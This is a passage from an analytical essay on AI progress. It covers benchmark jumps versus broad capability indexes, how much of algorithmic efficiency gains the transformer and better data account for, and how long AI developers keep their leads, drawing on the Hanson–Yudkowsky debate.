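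Ordinary progress could produce such a rise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, a gain almost exactly as large as the trend predicts for the five and a half months between their releases. In Epoch's formula, that gain can raise a benchmark score from 0.5% to 30% if the curve's steepness, a, is about 0.67. At that steepness, a score goes from 5% to 95% in about seven months of trend progress, compared with two years at a steepness of 0.2. ARC-AGI-3 may be steep because its puzzles require similar abilities, or because developers worked on those abilities after it appeared. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

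GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure. The new models since March added 62 percentage points, and the harness added 37. On the scale used in Epoch's formula, which treats the last few points before 100% as very hard to gain, the harness added slightly more than all the new models together. Comparing the 99.9% with March's 0.5% would therefore credit the models with a gain that came partly from the software around them.

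Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose almost as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 within seven months of each other. OpenAI claims 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

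The same model can show a large improvement on one test and an ordinary one on another. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also needed about half as much time per task, which the score doesn't reflect.

Composite indexes don't entirely remove this problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported on launch day that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Six days later, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead. The models hadn't changed, so the apparent size of the step depended on which tests the index included and how it weighted them.

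Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's trend, fitted to earlier models, predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Although GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, its score put it less than two months ahead of the trend in general capability.

### Why averages look smoother

*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test made of similar questions is very sensitive to changes in ability near the difficulty of those questions and barely responds to changes elsewhere. Suppose a model answers every question below its own ability level and none above it. If all the questions have a difficulty of 150, its score jumps from 0 to 100% as its ability passes that level. If their difficulty is spread evenly from 130 to 170, the same progress raises the score gradually, by 2.5 percentage points for each point of ability.

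Combining many tests has a similar effect, because their jumps come at different times. How much smoother the average becomes depends on whether the tests move together. Suppose 50 tests fluctuate around their trends by the same amount, and r is the correlation between any two of them. The fluctuation of the average, as a fraction of that of one test, is then:

√(r + (1 − r) ÷ 50)

If the tests are independent, the average fluctuates only 14% as much as a single test. If the correlation between tests is 0.3, it fluctuates 56% as much. Averaging therefore smooths out jumps in separate skills much more than an advance that improves many skills at once, so the o1 models' gains on the ECI deserve more weight than an equally sudden rise on one benchmark.

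The choice of benchmarks makes gains on single tests look especially dramatic. Researchers usually design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start low and can rise a long way. Commentators then pick out the benchmarks where scores rose fastest.

The better measure depends on the question. A company deciding whether AI can do a particular kind of work should look at tests of that work, where a sudden improvement could matter a great deal. A broad index is more relevant to Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute, which is about general ability.

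### Compared with other technologies

None of the measured steps comes near the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for other technologies. The three trends put o1 at most 3.7 years ahead, which is close to AlexNet's lead of three to six years in image recognition and to the largest lead in chess ratings.

The threshold is very hard to meet in a field that moves this quickly. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to score 140 points above it to be ten years ahead. By Epoch's rough conversion, that is 28 doublings of the time horizon, enough to go from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take 30,000 years.

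The record is also too short for us to learn much from the absence of such jumps. At the historical rate AI Impacts found, a clear jump worth a century or more of progress would have about a 0.3% chance of occurring in the 39 months the ECI table covers. If AI were 20 times as prone to such jumps, the chance would still be only about 6%.

ARC-AGI-3 can't be compared with the ships and bridges either, because it had no established trend before its scores rose. It is closer to the product features in which AI Impacts found most of its jumps. The ECI is more like a performance proxy, a kind of measure that jumped less often.

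A more useful comparison is the share of the total gain that came from the largest steps. The o1 models together accounted for 35% of the ECI's rise over a little more than three years. The neural network added to Stockfish in 2020 accounted for a similar share of that program's gain over about four years. In rayon manufacture, all the major changes together accounted for about 20% of the gain, and in oil refining, each major new process accounted for about 5% or 6% on average. By this measure, AI progress appears to come in larger steps than progress in the two factory industries. But an ECI step includes everything that changed between two models, from data and hardware to many small improvements in method, while Hollander counted individual changes inside a plant.

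## Whether a few ideas account for algorithmic progress

Steps on the ECI are too broad to show whether AI progress depends on a few deep ideas. To find out, researchers have to isolate the gains from better methods and then divide them among individual changes. Their results suggest that the move to the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in training language models. But the key measurements come from very small models, and a gain that looks huge in hindsight may have arrived over many years.

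### Separating methods from computation

Researchers usually measure how much better a new method is by the computation it saves. If it reaches the same performance as the old method with a third of the training computation, its efficiency gain is a factor of 3.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared published models using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it learned from and its date. They counted any improvement that size and amount of text could not explain as algorithmic progress. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

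The formula attributes this remainder to algorithms, but it also includes gains from better text, which improves a model even if the amount of text stays the same. A fit of this kind also gives only an overall rate, which could come from one large idea or many small ones.

### Crediting a single change

To measure how much one idea contributes, researchers replace it with the older version, retrain the model, and see how much more computation the model needs to reach the same performance. They call this an ablation.

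Suppose four changes reduce the computation needed by factors of 10, 2, 2 and 1.5. If the gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of 60. On a logarithmic scale, the largest change accounts for 56% of the gain (ln(10) ÷ ln(60)), each factor of 2 accounts for 17%, and the factor of 1.5 accounts for 10%.

Logarithmic shares are more useful than the amount of computation saved, because the amount saved depends on the order of the changes. If the original system needed 60 units of computation, the largest change saves 54 units when it comes first but only 9 when it comes last, while its logarithmic share is 56% in both cases.

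Credit is harder to divide among ideas when their gains don't simply multiply. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computation and data. A factor's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, taken over every order in which the factors could be added. Two ideas that add 5 points each alone but 30 together would get credit for 15 each, so the credits add up to the total gain. But testing every combination of ten changes would require 1,024 versions of the system, so most experiments replace one component at a time.

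### Small gains from most changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then measured how much more computation the model needed with each older component to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, and they chose 5.3 because every version could reach it.

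| Change | Purpose of the component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust each parameter | 1.87 |
| Normalising signals before each operation instead of after | Keeps training stable | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 |
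| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of adjustments during training | Under 1.05 |

The changes helped even less when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of everything in the table except the optimiser (first row). Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

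The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, so the combined effect of these refinements is uncertain even at this small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer uses attention to draw directly on earlier tokens. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 11.2 million. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much computation as the modern transformer and 4.69 times as much as the Retro transformer, so most of the gap was already there between the LSTM and the Retro transformer.

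These factors are far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues' work. Even after including published estimates for better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts, they could account for only about a 60-fold gain.

### Gains that grow with scale

The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened as the models improved. To reach a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 26 times as much computation as the transformer. This can happen if the transformer benefits more from each increase in computation. A model's loss falls towards a floor, E, roughly according to this rule:

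loss − E = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the training computation, and a and α depend on the design. If two designs have the same α, the newer one saves the same factor at every scale. If the older design has an exponent of α and the newer one has a larger exponent, β, the saving grows with the newer model's computation:

efficiency gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)

The constant k depends on the two designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the two gains were measured at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. By those figures, 30 times the computation quadrupled the transformer's advantage. At that rate, each further hundredfold increase in computation would raise the advantage about sevenfold.

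The Retro and modern transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the refinements between them should reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes innovations that help at every scale from those that help far more when computation is plentiful.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that grows with scale. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra computation mainly for larger models. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the model Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of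 measuring it.

They then extended both trends to the largest training runs. The percentages below are shares of the logarithmic gain, calculated from their factors.

| Change | At 10¹⁵ operations | 2023 frontier | 2025 frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 4.7 (61%) | 725 (74%) | 846 (68%) |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | Not counted | 3.7 (15%) | Nearly 10 (23%) |
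| Mixture of experts | 2 (27%) | 2 (8%) | 2 (7%) |
| Other refinements together | 1.3 (11%) | 1.3 (3%) | 1.3 (3%) |
| Total | 12.5 | 6,930 | 21,400 |

The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version keeps the total of 6,930. The latest revision of the full paper lowers the total to 3,360 and the transformer's factor to 352, but the transformer's share is still 72%.

Much of Chinchilla's share comes from correcting a mistake by Kaplan's team, which had used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and kept one training setting fixed when it should have varied. If developers had balanced model size and training text correctly from the start, the transformer would account for a factor of about 2,700 in 2023 by the same calculation, or 89% of the logarithmic gain.

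### How far to trust the extrapolation

According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 frontier was about 1.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as much, so a small error in the exponent makes a large difference to the estimate for 2023. If the 26-fold advantage had grown with the 0.3 power of computation beyond 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the modern transformer's full advantage in 2023 would be about 1,300-fold instead of 3,500-fold.

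The transformer's share of the tested gains depends much less on the extrapolation. Even if the advantage had stopped growing at 26-fold, the transformer would still account for about three quarters of those gains. But the tested gains would then total only about 52-fold, leaving a factor of over 400 that many small improvements could explain. The transformer would account for 30% of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, compared with 66% if the extrapolation is right.

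The gap may be larger than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 3.18 for changes they did not test. But if the computation needed halves every eight months, the gain over those eleven years is about 93,000-fold, and the remaining factor is about 13. On a logarithmic scale, untested changes would account for 12% of the gain using the first figure and 23% using the second.

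Other research is mixed on whether transformers improve faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues report that Droppo and Elibol (2021) found this in speech models, but that Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in translation between ordinary transformers and hybrids with LSTMs. Estimates of the gain from transformers when they were new are closer together. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 91-fold gain in 2017, Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch to transformers, and Sanderson and colleagues give a 20- to 50-fold gain at about 10¹⁹ operations.

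The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs equally, but researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers and had published very little on scaling LSTMs. The paper also left out improved LSTMs developed after 2018. If researchers had kept working on LSTMs and made them ten times as efficient, the transformer's advantage over the best alternative in 2023 would be about 70-fold instead of 725-fold.

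The table may understate the gain from mixture of experts, a design that divides part of a network into specialised sections and uses only a few of them for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with scale. Including a sevenfold gain in 2023 would lower the transformer's share from 74% to 65%, but three changes would still account for nearly all of the tested gain.

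Much of the measured progress also depended on larger training runs. Forethought cites the paper for a 21,400-fold gain at the frontier between 2017 and 2025, but only a 155-fold gain if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The paper also gives a figure of 20 at that scale, which can't be right if the gain grows with computation, because the experiments found a 26-fold gap with less computation.

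### The gain from reasoning models

The table leaves out the switch to reasoning models, which may be the largest recent change. Benchmark scores usually rise with the computation used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses this relationship to estimate how much more pre-training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training computation.

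Multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2025 by 10 to include reasoning would give reasoning roughly 19% of the logarithmic gain and lower the transformer's share to about 55%. This factor and the total aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from benchmark scores and the other from errors in predicting text. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, which a measure of training efficiency doesn't include.

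This gain may depend on scale too. Forethought points out that a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, so the method may barely work on small models. Epoch AI likewise thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2. If so, the date of a large gain may depend more on when computers became powerful enough to use an idea than on when someone had it.

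### The case for better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that more computation doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold between them, which seems hard to explain by changes in design alone.

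Training models on the output of other models can make efficiency appear to rise very fast. DistilBERT, an early example, was a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, but that 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT itself.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) tested data and methods separately. The experiment combined seven published training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same period. The models used up to 10¹⁹ operations and were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7, so data accounts for about 65% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

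These gains also overlapped. The measured joint gain from recipe and data was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the separate gains had multiplied, the newest recipe and data together would have been about 44 times as efficient as the oldest.

The result is compatible with a very large gain from the transformer, because every recipe in the experiment already used one. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. The two studies suggest that one design change dominated progress over the longer period and that better data mattered more afterwards.

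The gain from better data is uncertain for frontier models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites research in which filtering data helped at small scales but hurt performance when computation was plentiful. The benefit of better data could therefore shrink with scale while the transformer's advantage grows.

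The experiment compared only whole collections of data, and each collection differed from the last in several ways, including its sources and filters. Most of the gain could have come from one filtering technique or from hundreds of minor choices, so the results don't show whether data improves in many small steps.

Steven Byrnes gives a different breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He counts the transformer as a change to the core learning method and thinks other such changes have contributed perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018. He treats data and adjustments to particular hardware or model sizes separately. Developers always have more adjustments to make because their hardware and models keep changing, but he thinks the gains from any one setup are limited. His post relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence for the transformer's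 importance.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly efficiency improves. Epoch AI's essay on progress in AI software collects several estimates and adds its author's best guess of 10× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range given |
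|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Frontier models, 2012–2023 | 2.23 | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
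| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | None |

The ranges are not all of the same kind. For instance, the first covers one standard deviation, while Epoch AI's is an 80% interval.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level that other models have already reached. A developer can do this cheaply by training a small model on a larger one's answers, but that does not make it equally cheap to build a model better than any before it. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. The author accepted both as important limitations, and the critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up.

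Estimates from published models can also be too high or too low because laboratories differ. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. But the developers with the most computation may also have the best methods, which makes the effects of computation and methods hard to separate. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, for this reason, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

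*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score also fell, by five- to tenfold a year. Better methods contributed to that, but so did cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

A single advance looks much larger or smaller depending on the assumed rate of progress. A tenfold gain from reasoning models equals about five years of progress at 1.57 times a year, two years at 3 times, and seven months at 60 times.

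Steady measured progress can be the continuing effect of one old idea, so even a precise yearly rate would not show how many ideas were responsible. Suppose a developer uses the same kind of transformer every year and only increases the computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, although nobody had invented anything. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not rise at all.

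### Whether a large gain was a large step

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain in 2017 is already within the range of 10 to 100 that Hanson had said would impress him. But they compared two finished designs in retrospect, and a large difference between them doesn't show that the field made that progress in one step.

Many of the transformer's ingredients were already in use. Since 2014, translation programs had combined attention with networks that read one word at a time. Residual connections, which let signals skip past a layer, came from image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation and Adam were also older than the transformer. The transformer's main new idea was to drop the word-by-word network and rely on attention. It would therefore be fairer to compare the transformer with a network that already had attention than with a plain LSTM, and the gap might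 then be smaller.

Dropping the word-by-word part also lets a transformer process all the words of a training passage at once, which makes much better use of chips built for parallel work. Efficiency figures based on counting operations leave out this benefit, so the transformer could reduce training time by more than those figures suggest.

The gain also came over several years. The transformer appeared in 2017 as a translation system. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT applied it more widely in 2018, and GPT-3 used it at a much larger scale in 2020. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, its advantage grew from 91-fold in 2017 to 725-fold in 2023, so about a third of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came after 2017 as training runs grew.

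Even if the whole factor of 91 had arrived at once, it might not have been a ten-year discontinuity, because it equals 4.3 years of progress if efficiency doubles every eight months. But that average includes the transformer's contribution, so it overstates the earlier trend. Without the transformer, the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted improved efficiency by only about 23% a year, and at that rate the same gain would take 22 years. Most of those changes came after 2017, so neither rate is a good measure of the trend before 2017.

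Even so, the gains are unevenly spread. If the transformer were counted as five equally important ideas, each would have supplied about 15% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023, as much as Chinchilla did and far more than the 3% from all the refinements in the Retro comparison. A handful of ideas would still account for most of the tested gain. The reply that a few changes of method explain most algorithmic progress is therefore fairly convincing for training language models, but it is not evidence that performance jumped.

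Crediting algorithmic progress to a few changes also leaves out the smaller ones that made them usable. Gundlach and colleagues found that several refinements saved little computation but made training more stable, and large runs may fail without them. If so, these refinements are partly responsible for the transformer's gains at scale, much as later improvements were partly responsible for the success of fluid catalytic cracking.

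### Compared with other technologies

The rayon study left out the invention of the fibre, so a fair comparison should leave out the invention of the transformer. The main remaining gains up to 2023 are factors of 3.7 from Chinchilla, 2 from mixture of experts, 1.3 from other refinements and about 3 from better data. Gundlach and colleagues take the last figure from earlier research. Chinchilla and mixture of experts together account for 59% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If better data contributed a factor of 12 instead, their share would be 42%.

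Major changes produced about 20% of the savings at the rayon plants and about half of those in oil refining. Progress in language models therefore looks lumpier than in rayon and about as lumpy as in refining once the basic design exists. The comparison is rough because the figures for gains from data come from smaller models than the other figures, and the factory studies measured costs instead of computation.

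The transformer looks less unusual beside other algorithms in computer science, which are a closer comparison. In the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied, the advantage of a better method also grew with the size of the problem. If a family has had only one such improvement, that improvement accounts for all of the gain by their measure. The transformer's share of 68% to 74% would not stand out beside such a family, although it might beside large programs that combine many algorithms.

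Nobody seems to have properly compared how concentrated progress is in AI and elsewhere. Ho and colleagues compared the speed of algorithmic progress with the speed of hardware progress, which doesn't show how concentrated either one is. A better study would take other large programs, such as video compressors or route planners, and rebuild versions from different years. Researchers could then replace one component at a time and measure the extra computation needed for the same result, using problems of the size people had in each year. They would need to allow for how fast those problems grew, because rapid growth can enlarge the effect of one good idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the computation used for frontier AI models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and few other programs have had such a rapid increase.

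## How far ahead a single step puts its developer

The transformer may account for most of the measured gain in training language models, but it did not give Google a lasting lead. Google's researchers published the design, and OpenAI soon built its GPT models on it. How far a step puts its developer ahead depends on how many abilities it improves at once and how soon rivals can take the same step.

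### The argument from breadth

Hanson expects leads in general AI to be short, partly because it is broad. He builds on his 2016 comparison of firms with nations, which grow more steadily because their growth averages over many firms.

Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 equal industries, and each has a one-in-ten chance of doubling its output in any year. A single industry doesn't grow at all in most years and grows by 100% in the others. The whole economy grows by 10% a year on average. If the industries double independently of one another, the economy's growth stays between about 8% and 12% in 19 years out of 20.

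If a general AI has a nation's range of abilities, its progress should be about as smooth as a nation's. Hanson also expected that many teams in many firms would share in building such an AI, and that none would get far ahead. A small team can improve one product in secret, he reasoned, but a nation that closed its borders to outside ideas would hurt itself badly.

The economy in this example grows smoothly because each innovation helps only one industry. But an innovation that raises output by 20% in every industry raises the total by 20%, however many industries there are. Hanson accepted that some innovations are more general than others. As he understood the case for foom, a small, secretive team could find innovations far more general than earlier ones in software, perhaps by relying on mathematics and basic theory.

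### Lumpy innovations and lumpy services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler gave a different reason to doubt that one system would take over. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translating, designing and testing, rather than one agent with its own goals. One of these services would be developing new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

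In his response, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson pointed out that he and Drexler were arguing about different kinds of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy when single advances bring large gains, while a service is lumpy when one system has to do many tasks because dividing them among several would be much less efficient. A chatbot that translates, writes programs and answers legal questions is a lumpy service, even if thousands of small improvements made it good at them.

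Several of Drexler's critics expected services to be lumpy. Rohin Shah argued that deep learning usually works better when one system learns a whole task than when engineers divide it into parts. He expected separate services to come first, and a single general agent to outperform them later at most tasks. Peter McCluskey worried that if people had to check every subtask in a project to cure cancer, the checks might delay the cure by hours or months. That delay would be a reason to use a unified agent instead.

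Hanson answered with the economics of firms. Firms tend to make something themselves when the work needs close coordination with their other choices or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy it otherwise. He noted that Marx had expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and that most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would grow so large. He thought people who expected AI to be one unified thing were making a similar mistake, since even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

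So far, the critics have been closer to the truth about services. A single general-purpose model can now translate, write programs and do many other tasks, and most companies adapt such a model instead of training a new one for each task.

### One expensive step, then many cheap ones

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used this change to argue against Hanson. He imagined that automating each task in the economy, such as translation or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would then automate the tasks slowly, one after another. He compared this with a world where building general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

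| Total spending | Tasks automated at $1 trillion each | Tasks automated with general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| $1.1 trillion | 1 | 101 |
| $2 trillion | 2 | 1,001 |

The first task is equally hard in both worlds, but in the second world almost all the other tasks follow soon after. Barnett called this one big innovation lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. This is a good answer to the argument from breadth, because progress on each task is no longer independent of progress on the others.

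Barnett chose the prices only as an illustration, and he accepted that generality comes in degrees. GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that a model that can automate almost everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a factor of 4.2 a year, that increase would take about eight to 16 years, or about four and a half to nine if better methods also made computation three times as effective every year. Either period is short for a change to an entire economy, but it leaves time for many releases along the way.

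A large fixed cost also doesn't determine which firm gets ahead. If three firms each spend $999 billion at the same pace, they finish together. Barnett expected only a few firms to compete, because few could afford the cost and a model trained with a hundredth of the leader's computation would have almost no customers. But if training computation grows 4.2-fold a year, a firm using a hundredth of the leader's is more than three years behind, and several firms are much closer than that.

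According to scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026, Google matched GPT-5 about three months after its release, and Anthropic did so after about six. Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba took eight or nine months. These times are approximate because each score has an error of several points. Barnett was right that one model can serve many tasks, and Hanson was right that several firms would supply such models. But the models' breadth doesn't explain why several firms supply them, since each firm improves many abilities at once.

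### Changes of leader

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at 98 days.

These figures from Epoch AI count models, so OpenAI loses the lead whenever it releases something better than its own last model. Combining each developer's consecutive records gives much longer leads:

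| Developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended the last of these leads in June 2026, according to the September edition of the index. In the July edition, it was still 0.3 points behind OpenAI's best model. Before June 2026, the lead had passed from one developer to another only eight times. OpenAI had held it about 80% of the time since February 2024, though never for long before a rival passed it.

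The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of Epoch AI's data: that GPT-4 was so far ahead when it appeared that rivals needed a year to match it, and that competition has become much fiercer since then. Both may be true, but how long a model holds the top score is a poor measure of either, because it can lose the lead by a tiny amount. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The first record-setting model whose whole 90% interval lay above GPT-4's was OpenAI's own o1-mini, 18 months after GPT-4.

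### How far behind the others are

The followers' lag is a better guide to how quickly an advantage disappears. Epoch AI measured this lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January to May 2026, it compared the best open model with the frontier and found the most recent date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

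The four-month estimate is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counted one as having caught up if it won at least 5% of comparisons using randomly redrawn benchmark scores. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher raises the estimated lag to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which is closer to the six-month estimate. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more to public ones.

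Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI also reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A firm therefore has to keep improving its models to keep its advantage.

### How long copying takes

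AlphaGo Zero and the first reasoning models are useful tests because each introduced a method that rivals then had to reproduce. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's design in October 2017. In May 2018, about six and a half months later, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which used the same approach and had won all 14 of its games against four top professionals. Nobody could test it against AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind never released that program.

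OpenAI released its first reasoning models, including o1-mini, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had trained them. A little over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and published its training method. An updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), close to o1's 142.7. Epoch AI's data show that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had already passed o1 in March 2025, about six and a half months after o1-mini's release.

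Rivals took about as long to copy a secret method as a published one. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the second method may have been easier. But the cases suggest that secrecy offers limited protection when rivals know that a method works, can use the finished product and may already have similar projects.

### Large steps with short leads

A short lead is weak evidence that the step that produced it was small. The atomic bomb was one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found, yet the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the United States. The lead depended on how long the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb, and spies shortened that time.

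The reasoning models show the same thing on a smaller scale. The o1 models raised the ECI record by 12.7 points in total. Models without reasoning were improving by 6.4 points a year, so a rival that kept using the older method would have needed about two years to catch up. Google caught up in about six months because it adopted the new method.

Leads can also be short because rivals work on the same idea at the same time. Suppose two laboratories pursue the same project, and their finishing dates vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of three months. The winner will finish about 3.4 months ahead on average. With five such laboratories, the average lead over the runner-up falls to about two months. Neither figure depends on how large a gain the project produces.

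Leads in AI look short in calendar time compared with some in older technologies. Houdry's catalytic cracking process came into use in 1936, and fluid catalytic cracking, an important rival, did not reach refineries until 1942. A few hand-picked cases can't show what is typical, and AI changes so fast that a few months can matter more than they would in oil refining. Still, nothing in the record suggests that AI developers keep their advantages unusually long.

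### Models outside the rankings

Rankings of public models can understate a developer's lead. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears. Its July table lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score.

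The length of OpenAI's lead depends on whether o3 is dated from its announcement or from its release four months later. By release date, Google led for the three weeks before o3 came out, with a model that scored about 2.4 points lower. If o3 counts from its announcement, and the released version was no better than the announced one, Google never led in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's lead would then have lasted about 14 months, from September 2024 to November 2025, which is longer than GPT-4's lead.

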